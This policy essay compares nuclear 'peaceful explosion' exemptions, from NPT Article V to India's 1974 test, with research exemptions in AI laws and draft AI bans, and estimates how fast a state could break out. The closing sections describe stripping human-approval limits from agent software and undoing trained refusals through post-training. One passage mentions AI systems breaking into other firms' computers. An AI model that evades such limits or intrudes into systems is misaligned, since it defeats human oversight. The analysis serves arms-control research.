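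Several states without nuclear weapons objected that they would be giving up a valuable technology. Article V was the compromise. It promises that the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" will be available to them without discrimination, and that the price of the explosives will be as low as possible and exclude development costs. A nuclear power would bring and detonate its own device without sharing the technology. Providing the benefit without the technology may also be useful in designing exemptions for AI. No country ever used Article V. American officials worked with the Thai government on studies of a canal across southern Thailand, and with Egypt and West Germany on studies of flooding an Egyptian desert basin, but neither project went ahead.

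Latin American governments had written a less definite rule into the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967. Article 18 allows members to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons", as long as they respect the rest of the treaty. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has characteristics suited to war. Argentina and Brazil concluded that they could build and explode their own civil devices. The United States and Britain replied that every nuclear explosive then known was suited to war, so Article 18 would not permit any explosions until someone invented a device that wasn't suited to war.

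The text supported both readings, and neither Argentina nor Brazil ever tested the question by exploding a device. In 1991 they settled it by agreeing that there was then no technical way to distinguish peaceful from military nuclear explosives, and they gave up both for as long as that remained true.

### India's test of 1974

India took part in negotiating the NPT but refused to sign it, so neither Article II nor Article V applied to India. When India tested a nuclear device, it relied on the category of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the two superpowers had made respectable, and on the wording of its contracts with the countries that had supplied its equipment.

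India's decision to study peaceful nuclear explosions dates from late 1964. China had tested its first bomb that October, two years after defeating India in a border war. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear program, argued publicly for a nuclear deterrent, but Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed nuclear weapons. According to *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010), Bhabha then offered him a compromise, the ability to make a "peaceful nuclear explosive", and Shastri gave in. Abraham and Ramana, two scholars critical of the program, quote Shastri's speech to parliament that November, in which he spoke of "nuclear devices" that could make big tunnels and clear away mountains.

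The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied as development aid. India had promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The United States provided the heavy water that the reactor needed to run, on a similar condition. India's purpose test was in these supply contracts. Neither contract defined "peaceful", which left India to interpret the word, and international inspectors did not monitor the reactor.

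The suppliers noticed the problem well before the test. By 1968 Canadian officials were uneasy about signs that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records. In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not consider explosives made with CIRUS plutonium a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. India replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, Firstpost reports from the same records. Although each government now knew how the other read the contract, the United States did not cancel it, and India went ahead with the test.

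Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorized work on a nuclear device on 7 September 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. The physicist Raja Ramanna led a team of about 75 scientists and engineers, who used a simplified version of the Nagasaki bomb's design. He later said the planners had avoided putting decisions on paper. The US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India grew suspicious in 1973, partly because Ramanna refused him access to the main nuclear research center for an experiment that Indian officials had already approved. But American intelligence agencies were not looking for signs of a test, and the explosion surprised them.

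India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert shortly after eight on the morning of 18 May 1974, with a force that it put at 12 kilotons. All India Radio announced that the explosion was "for peaceful purposes". Two hours later, according to Sarkar (2012) in *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, the Indian foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, summoned an American diplomat. Singh said that India needed to keep up with a technology useful for mining and moving earth, and that it remained "absolutely committed" against military uses of nuclear energy. The diplomat answered that his government didn't believe anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one.

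In January 1975 Ramanna and a colleague presented technical details of the test at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy. They described the test as a step toward the industrial uses that the agency had recognized. But in 1997 Ramanna said that "a bomb is a bomb" and that the test "was not all that peaceful".

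### Cover, sincerity or something in between

Ramanna's later statement is strong evidence that the label was misleading, because he led the work and had once defended the label. India's conduct supports this too, since it never followed the test with a civil explosion and kept the preparations secret even though, by its own account, they broke no rule. The label also let India claim that it had kept its promise to Canada, which an openly military test would have broken. Writing from a research institute in Pakistan, Hafeez (2024) sees the civil program as cover for a weapons option from the beginning in *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*. Abraham and Ramana also think that India's nuclear officials adopted the label to disguise their move into weapons design.

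The case for a more innocent reading rests on India's conduct after the test. A British assessment circulated in NATO estimated that India could have a nuclear weapon within six to twelve months. But India did not build an arsenal, and Sarkar dates the decision to begin a weapons program to about 1988 or 1989. She argues that this restraint contradicted a common assumption that any state able to build the bomb will do so. India also kept asking why only the superpowers should be allowed peaceful explosions, which was a reasonable question in 1974, when the Soviet program was expanding and the IAEA was still holding technical meetings on the subject.

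Joshi provides the best evidence from Indian archives. In December 1974 India's Finance Ministry, which wanted to cut military spending, argued that the explosion should count as a deterrent because an aircraft could drop a small nuclear weapon on a Pakistani target. The Defense Ministry replied indignantly the following month that India had neither a tactical nuclear weapon nor a way of delivering one, and that the "nuclear blast" played "no part whatsoever" in its preparations. India had only a few short-range missile projects, and in July 1975 one of Mrs. Gandhi's closest advisers wrote of his "horror" at the state of the whole field.

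Both ministries had budgetary reasons for their positions, so neither is a neutral source. But the Finance Ministry's suggestion would hardly have come as such a shock if the armed forces had been planning to use the device. Defense planners in 1973 and 1974 also saw little danger of a Chinese nuclear attack. However, the prime minister's office controlled nuclear policy, and no record of Mrs. Gandhi's thinking is available. She could have wanted a long-term option that she had no reason to discuss with either ministry. Joshi's *Waiting for the Bomb* finds that Indian leaders of the late 1960s and early 1970s did not support a crash weapons program, which is consistent with a slower one.

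These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mrs. Gandhi's government may have been truthful when it said it had no plans for an arsenal, but misleading when it implied that it had tested a mining tool. The test gave India a latent weapons capability, with a tested design and a supply of plutonium. If the British estimate was right, India's breakout time was under a year for a simple weapon, though longer for a force that could reliably deliver one. No treaty India had joined forbade this, so it could stay in that position indefinitely.

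### What it cost India

Other governments had no grounds for declaring India's test illegal under any treaty, because the 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground explosions and India had not signed the NPT. The only agreements India might have broken were its supply contracts. A senior State Department official told American diplomats that Washington considered the use of its heavy water a violation, but the Nixon administration said publicly that India had broken no agreement with the United States. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger issued a mild statement, and the head of the French atomic energy commission sent congratulations.

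Canada reacted more strongly and ended all nuclear cooperation with India in 1976. The United States and six other exporters began meeting in London to agree on common rules, so that buyers could not play one seller off against another. Dean Rust, an arms control official, says in an interview in ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, that the exporters met in near secrecy for the first 18 months because they feared that developing countries would accuse them of running a cartel. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still exists. American and Canadian officials also pressed governments that had put off joining the NPT to ratify it, and South Korea, Italy and Japan did so within about two years of the test.

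Congress imposed the lasting penalty in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Under the act, countries not recognized as nuclear-weapon states could buy American nuclear fuel and equipment only if they accepted international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused, so it lost its American fuel after a transition period. France supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors until 1993. By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted the same condition, and India was cut off from most nuclear trade.

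The test also affected Pakistan, India's main rival, though it did not start Pakistan's bomb program. Pakistan's leaders had decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India. Hafeez argues that without the test they would have pursued it with less zeal. Rust recalls that Pakistani efforts to buy parts for a uranium enrichment plant, based on designs stolen in Europe, became visible in the following years. This is better evidence of a rival's reaction than anything in the history of biodefense. But Pakistan was responding to a nuclear explosion by a recent enemy, which is far more alarming than research with an uncertain purpose.

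### How governments closed the category

Members of the NPT met in 1975 to review the treaty and concluded that civil explosions were still "at the stage of development and study". They asked the IAEA to continue examining them, and added that access to the technology must not lead to the spread of nuclear explosives. India did not attend. The members made a similar statement in 1980, and Article V gradually lost its practical effect.

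In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Exempting civil explosions from that limit would have let either side test a larger warhead by describing the test as excavation. Soviet negotiators wanted civil explosions of up to 400 or 600 kilotons for a canal to carry water from northern rivers toward the Caspian. The Americans insisted on the same limit for civil and weapons explosions.

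The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two governments signed in May 1976, applied the 150-kiloton limit to each civil explosion. It also allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons, because digging a canal means setting off a row of charges together. For any group above 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers and place sensors in holes near the charges to measure each one separately. The treaty was the first American arms control agreement to provide for on-site observation.

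Such measurements could confirm that each charge was within the limit, but they could not rule out that its designers had learned something about weapons from it. This was tolerable because both countries could legally test weapons up to the same size, so labeling an explosion civil gained them little. Neither country ever carried out a civil explosion large enough to require observers. In the late 1980s they rewrote the rules to require inspection above 35 kilotons and yield measurements above 50, and the treaty came into force in 1990, after the last Soviet civil explosion.

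Under a complete ban on weapons tests, the same label would be far more valuable, because only countries with civil programs would still be learning from nuclear explosions. The issue returned as soon as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating such a ban in 1977. Soviet negotiators informally suggested using American devices for Soviet projects and Soviet devices for American ones, opening their designs to the Americans, or building the explosives together. The Americans showed little interest. On 2 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced he would accept a moratorium on civil explosions for as long as the treaty lasted. But the talks failed for other reasons, and the Soviet Union carried out 66 more civil explosions.

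When negotiations resumed in 1994, Russia no longer pressed for an exemption, but China did, despite never having shown interest in civil explosions before. It is hard to know whether Chinese officials wanted to keep open a route to further testing or simply something to trade away. On 6 June 1996 they dropped the demand and proposed that a later conference reconsider the question.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including civil ones. Under Article VIII, members are to hold a review conference ten years after the treaty enters into force, and any member may then ask it to consider permitting underground civil explosions. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and any amendment it recommended would have to rule out military benefits. Any member could also block the amendment itself. Nobody has found a way to rule out the military benefits,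 so China gained little more than the right to raise the subject again.

That conference has not been scheduled because the treaty has not entered into force. Forty-four named states with nuclear technology must all ratify it first. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. For the nuclear powers, the ban on civil explosions therefore depends mostly on voluntary restraint. Non-nuclear members of the NPT remain bound by its Article II.

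### Abuse or lack of value

The dates of the American and Soviet programs fit poorly with the obvious explanation that India's test ended peaceful nuclear explosions. Plowshare, the American program, was already failing when India tested. Its excavation work was over, and it had carried out its last field experiment a year earlier. James Schlesinger, who joined the AEC in 1971, had recognized the basic problem that civil explosions could matter economically only if a country used them at many sites, each of which might release radioactivity near people's homes. The Soviet Union, where public opinion was less of a concern, carried out 84 of its 122 peaceful explosions after India's test. The Soviet explosions ended with a moratorium on weapons testing, as reporters were beginning to reveal their locations.

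India's test had more effect on which countries could call a nuclear explosion peaceful. After 1974, suppliers no longer accepted that a country outside the NPT could use their material for peaceful explosions, and the United States wrote that position into law. Article II of the treaty had already barred its non-nuclear members from acquiring such explosives, because the drafters knew that a peaceful device was the same as a weapon. The danger of abuse was enough to restrict the exemption to countries that had the bomb.

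The nuclear powers gave up the exemption for peaceful explosions once they had little to lose. In 1961, the United States hoped to dig a canal with nuclear explosives and was willing to let Soviet inspectors look inside its devices in return for an exemption. In 1977, after its Plowshare program for peaceful explosions had ended, it ignored a very similar offer from Moscow. The military risk had not changed much, but the expected benefit had largely disappeared.

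India made the plutonium for its test in a reactor and separated it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. After 1974, governments had as much reason to distrust reprocessing as to distrust peaceful explosions, and the Carter administration tried to discourage it. But Japan, Switzerland and Spain wanted to reprocess fuel for their power stations. Rust recalls that the United States eventually approved most requests to reprocess, after long delays and with many conditions.

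## Research exemptions in AI laws and proposed AI bans

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors as well as defense ministries. A second clause excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A third excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

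The words "exclusively" and "sole" narrow these clauses. The Act covers drone software that a company sells to both an army and farmers, and it covers a military system if the police later use it. But nobody has to apply for the exclusion. An army can disregard the Act if it considers its system military, and the Act has no procedure for checking that judgment.

The preamble to the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI: the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and international law is a better framework for AI that armies use in connection with lethal force. Research is excluded to protect scientific freedom and avoid slowing innovation. The military exclusion therefore mostly reflects who has the power to regulate, not a judgment about whether military AI is safe.

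The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024, with exclusions similar to the EU's. The convention does not cover national defense. Members need not apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This condition depends on possible harm, whatever the researcher's purpose, but each state applies it to its own laboratories.

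Both texts regulate AI rather than ban it. The AI Act prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and attaches duties to others. Building an AI agent is legal, so a European government has little reason to disguise one as research, and the exclusions have not faced the pressure a ban would create. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly about delaying and simplifying the Act's duties, not about these exclusions.

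Copying the AI Act's wording into a ban would be a mistake if the aim is to stop states from building the banned systems, even though governments have already accepted that wording. It would exempt an army without requiring any justification. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention at least requires an army to have a justification for the types and quantities of germs it holds.

### Compute limits in two draft treaties

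The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on limits on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either again would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

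Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the limits low. A numerical limit avoids arguments about motives, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations exceeds it whether the developer wants to build a weapon or cure cancer.

Enforcing a limit on operations requires counting them, so the draft also controls the chips that perform them. Outside monitored facilities, it prohibits any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, and real training is slower. The chip limit therefore makes it hard for a small unmonitored laboratory to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but not the lower one of 10²².

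*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related text on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft has the same two thresholds and adds a lower one, of 10²³ operations, for *post-training*. This is further training of an existing model that shapes its behavior, including its ability to act as an agent. The lower limit would apply to every model that exists when the treaty takes effect, because any further training of those models would count as post-training.

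Under this draft's approval process, a government would report each mid-sized training run to a new international agency before the run started, with all the training code and an estimate of the operations needed. The agency's staff could examine the training data under supervision. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though the agency could extend that deadline. During training, the agency could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

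Article IV of the draft contains the research exemption. By a two-thirds vote, the agency's executive council may authorize "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, provided the agency's director-general considers the activity safe. A carveout can allow training above 10²⁴ operations under the agency's oversight, or make approval automatic for smaller runs.

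The exemption considers only the quantity of training below the limit, but above it an international body also judges the purpose before the work begins. The draft does not define a safety evaluation or set an upper limit on how much training one may involve. Testing a finished model usually takes little training, so a carveout above 10²⁴ would be most useful to a laboratory that wanted to build a large new model to study. After the study, the laboratory would have a model that the treaty otherwise prohibits. Article IV does not require the model's destruction, though the council could.

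The council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by region. A carveout would need ten votes, so a member that wanted one would have to persuade nine others. The permanent members would have no veto, and all five together could not block a carveout that the ten elected members supported. Scher and colleagues propose a smaller council, at first only the United States and China, because they lead in AI and an agreement is easier to adjust when few governments have to consent. If both had to agree, neither could exempt its own laboratories without its main rival's permission.

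That would be a strict check as long as the two distrusted each other. It would be weaker if both wanted large models, since each could approve the other's "safety" projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's civil nuclear explosions. Other countries in the treaty would then see the two leaders use an exemption that the rest had little chance of getting.

The If Anyone Builds It draft also reverses the usual burden of proof about purpose. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. In the whaling case, the judges had to examine Japan's sample sizes and publications to decide whether its program was really for science. Under this draft, an unauthorized training run over the limit would be enough to establish the aim, and a government claiming a medical purpose would have to make that case before the run.

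### Research on better methods

Limiting compute does not stop researchers from finding methods that need less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on AI methods as well, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

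Their Article VIII separates controlled research from prohibited research, which gives officials an option between allowing and banning work that is worrying but useful. Deciding which category a project belongs to is difficult. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions over a long task could be safety research but could also produce a better agent. Under the companion draft, the director-general could redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved it.

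Inspectors are also supposed to be able to detect restricted research from mid-sized training runs. They would check that each run used only approved methods, for example from a published list, and would treat a new method as a sign of restricted research. A laboratory with a real safety idea would have to get its method approved before trying it at that scale.

Scher and colleagues have a strong reason to leave some safety research lawful, since the ban could not end without it. They want the restrictions to last until conditions are safe, and one possible condition is that researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in *alignment*, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. That record would be hard to build if nobody could train or test anything. Scher and colleagues also want to keep the benefits of narrow AI, such as self-driving cars.

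Scher and colleagues do not accept every project with a safety purpose. Some AI companies hope to have advanced AI do the alignment research, which might make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that more capable ones could be dangerous before anyone knows how to control them. They object to building such systems for any purpose, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from building a nuclear explosive, even to dig a reservoir.

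They also do not rely on defense. To a government that says it needs powerful AI to protect itself against someone else's, they answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to stop, and that attackers may get ahead even where defense would eventually win. This is an argument against trusting defensive technology to replace a ban. It is less effective against a state that accepts the ban but wants some defensive research in case others cheat.

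Article VII of the Scher draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, presumably including some that do military or intelligence work. The ban would still apply there. Governments may insist on this limit before they let foreigners near their secrets. The Soviet case shows the risk of limiting access, because foreign inspectors never got into the military institutes.

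### A US bill without a research exemption

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill has not become law. In a summary published three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they wrote that "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The summary names no exemption for research, defense or government work.

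It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and it includes any system that "can easily be modified" to do so. A laboratory therefore could not stay within the law by stopping just short of the forbidden system, although a court would have to decide which modifications count as easy.

The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system showing even one of six "precursor" traits. Deployment includes use inside a company as well as release to the public. Two of the traits are the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The magazine opposes the bill, but its main criticism relies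 on the sponsors' own statements that today's models already have both abilities.

If that reading is right, the ban on possession would be a serious problem for safety research. A university that kept a hacking-capable model on its own computers to study how to restrain it would hold a forbidden system, and its defensive purpose might not exempt it. The sponsors may not have intended this. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* focuses on the conduct of AI companies, including recent cases of their systems breaking into other firms' computers.

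A separate part of the bill works more like a license. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that this part would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. That threshold is ten times the strict limit in the two draft treaties, and the EU's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, which could not grant one for superintelligence.

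A bill with no military exemption can still fail to bind the military, because American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The phrase "person or entity" is broader, but it doesn't mention federal agencies. Sponsors who want the ban to cover the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would be safest naming them in the bill.

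The new department would also need its own exemption. Its duties would include monitoring the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervising the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Its staff could hardly do this without access to systems that others are forbidden to possess. The exemption is reasonable, and germ-weapons inspectors would need a similar one, but it would place the most dangerous models within reach of one government department.

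Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since talked about a narrower bill for the next Congress, to ban AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the current bill uses the term for this, "recursive self-improvement", only once and does not define it. A narrower ban would probably spare the university with the hacking-capable model, but its drafters would have to decide whether anyone may build a self-improving system to study it.

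### A British bill that rejects the research defense

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, wrote a bill for Britain with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill in September 2026. Bills like this one, which do not come from the government, very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

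ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* explicitly rejects a research exemption. A person accused of intentionally working toward superintelligence could not plead that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", or that it was meant to bring benefits of any kind. This would rule out the excuse that Biopreparat's staff gave to curious local officials. The maximum penalty would be life in prison.

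The bill also leaves little room for sincere safety researchers. It covers recklessness, and a court judging recklessness would credit the accused only for extra precautions meant to prevent the creation of a superintelligent system, not for those meant to manage its dangers. A laboratory that built such a system inside an excellent containment facility, in order to learn how to contain one, would get no credit for the facility.

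Unlike the treaties, the bill takes account of how independently an AI acts. It would restrict four kinds of ability: cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can use it "independently", with people playing a nominal part or merely following the system's directions. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these abilities, such as filtering their training data.

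A separate offense covers automated AI research. An AI conducts such research with "material autonomy" if it determines or strongly influences the goals or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore avoid this offense by having a person approve each of these stages, even if the system could continue alone. The approvals might be careful or become a formality, and removing them would require no further training. The test is sensible as a rule about conduct, because human approval keeps an agent under control, but it does little to limit what the system could do if the approvals stopped.

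The main prohibitions bind the Crown, the legal term for the British state, so the armed forces and intelligence services would have no general permission to build systems that companies are banned from building. This clause matters because British statutes do not normally bind the Crown unless they say so or clearly imply it.

The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would enforce the ban. Inspectors authorized by the minister could enter business premises, examine records and test an AI system without its owner watching. They would have to consider the need to protect information important to national security. If a suspected laboratory belonged to the Defense Ministry, the Home Secretary would have to decide whether to investigate another minister's project. The bill gives foreign inspectors no right of entry, but it would require the government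 to seek an international agreement that includes inspections.

### Who would decide

The table below compares the research exemptions. If a text has none, the second column shows who, if anyone, could permit the nearest lawful activity.

| Text | Who grants permission | What the test depends on | Are militaries covered? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nobody; the exclusions are automatic | Purpose | No | Nobody, for excluded systems |
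| Council of Europe convention | Each state for national security; otherwise automatic | Purpose, plus possible harm for research | No | Each state |
| Scher and colleagues | Authorities under a council led by the US and China | Quantity and type of research | Yes, with lighter access at sensitive sites | International inspectors and rival governments |
| If Anyone Builds It | Ten of 15 council members | Quantity, then purpose above the limit | Yes | International agency |
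| Sanders-Casar bill | New federal department, but not for superintelligence | Capability and quantity | Not stated in the summary | The same department |
| ControlAI's bill | Nobody | Capability and degree of independence | Yes | Home Secretary's inspectors |

Under the two European texts, a government can exempt its own project by calling it military, and other members have no procedure for testing the claim. The Sanders-Casar bill lets the US government decide what is exempt. That is normal for a national law, but it would matter if the United States asked China to rely on the bill. An American department would be issuing charters to American companies, and Chinese officials could not be sure that the ban applied to the Pentagon. The British bill is stricter on paper than the others, but a foreign government would still depend on the Home Secretary to find violations by the British state.

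A treaty could easily reproduce this weakness. Most arms control treaties require each member to pass its own laws against the banned activity, and governments could write research exemptions into those laws unless the treaty prohibited them. The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids this for large training runs, because a national authority cannot approve one alone. It leaves runs below 10²² operations entirely to national governments, along with any use of existing models that involves no training. Scher and colleagues focused on training because controlling how people run finished models would take more invasive measures. They add that this choice works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run.

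## What AI capability a state could keep under an exemption

Both draft treaties would leave existing AI models in use, so when a ban began, a state would already have much of what it needed to violate it. A safety program under a research exemption would add to this latent capability, because its staff would study the strongest models available. Latent capability in AI has five main parts: stored model weights, chips, trained staff, unpublished methods, and the software that turns a model into an agent.

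The table below estimates how much of each part a licensed safety program could lawfully hold, and how long the remaining step would take a state with a large AI industry. The times are rough, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question how long an actor would need to reach a given AI capability from different starting points.

| Part | What a safety program could hold | What a violation would still need | Time |
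|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full copies of the strongest existing models | A copy at an unmonitored site, or an end to monitoring | Minutes to hours |
| Chips | Enough to run and retrain those models | More chips, taken from civil data centers | Days to weeks |
| Staff | People who can train and test agents | New orders, and people willing to follow them | Days |
| Methods | Training recipes and results from small experiments | A trial at full scale | Weeks |
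| Agent software | Programs that let a model use tools over long tasks | Removal of limits and human approvals | Hours to days |

A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection could carry out of a laboratory in about 13 minutes. Safety researchers need the weights themselves to study how a model reaches its answers, so even an honest program would ask for them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a capable government may be able to steal weights despite strict security. A state other than the one that granted the exemption could therefore end up with a copy to keep in reserve.

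Chips would take the longest to obtain from nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps both so that people can go on using AI. They acknowledge the objection that this makes the breakout time too short. At the price they give for 2025, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $310 million. According to *Our latest work*, by the research group Epoch AI, a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or about 10,000 every half day.

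A genuine safety program might need far fewer chips. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, says safety research usually takes much less computing than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). But allowing the program only a few chips would not prevent the state from taking over chips that businesses were using.

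Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A safety program would employ some of them and keep them in practice. Their skills would carry over to prohibited work, since someone who can train an agent to follow rules can also train it to do harder tasks. They could refuse to take part in a violation, but the state may need fewer of them than it once did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

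AI companies treat their unpublished methods as valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A safety program that trained its own models would need similar methods and would develop more. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a state that had stayed within a limit on training could not be sure how useful the methods it had collected were.

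### Turning a studied model into a working agent

By itself, a language model only produces text. Agent software gives it a goal and a record of events so far, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, adds the result to the record, and repeats. An action might be running a program or sending a message. A basic version of the software is short. A safety laboratory would have a good version, because the laboratory has to watch agents attempt long tasks.

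A model also has to choose actions well, and it learns much of this in post-training. The most important method for this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines many tests, began to rise almost twice as fast as before. The change roughly coincided with the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

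Anthropic's engineering suggests that letting a model act matters a great deal. The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company adopted. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. The models also improved a great deal over those fifteen months, so these figures can't show how much of the increase came from the agent software or from post-training.

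How much work a state would need to do to violate the ban depends on what its laboratory has been studying. A program that only looks for tumors in scans has no general abilities to build on, so no software would make it a useful agent. A general model that answers questions would need agent software and probably some post-training. An agent already works, as a civil nuclear explosive does, so the state would only have to remove the restrictions on it.

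Some restrictions are settings in the surrounding software, such as a rule that a person must approve each purchase, and an engineer can change them in minutes. Others come from training, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Further post-training can weaken these, and it is probably easier to undo a refusal than to teach a new skill. Safety researchers also document when an agent loses track of its task or misreads an instruction, and an engineer could use those records to decide what to fix in order to build a better agent.

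### The breakout arithmetic

The length of a training run depends on how many operations it needs and how fast the chips perform them:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. At 40 percent utilization, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second.

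Training a new model with 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took, would then take about 290 days. Post-training an existing model with 10²³ operations would take about 7 hours. Other governments could discover the longer run, debate it and impose sanctions before it finished, but the shorter run could be over before they had time to respond.

The 7-hour figure covers only the computing. Reinforcement learning usually achieves lower utilization than ordinary training, because chips sit idle while the model writes out its attempts and programs check them. At 10 percent utilization, the run would take 28 hours. Engineers also rarely succeed the first time, and ten runs of that length would take about 12 days. They would also have to prepare tasks for the model to practice on, but an exempt laboratory might already have these, since it would use similar tasks to test agents.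 Breakout would therefore probably take days or weeks for a state that starts with a strong model.

More chips shorten both runs in proportion. With 100,000 chips, the 10²⁶-operation run would take 29 days. A state willing to wait could also do the post-training with very few chips. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored sites, would need about six months for 10²³ operations, provided that the model fitted in their memory, which the largest models would not.

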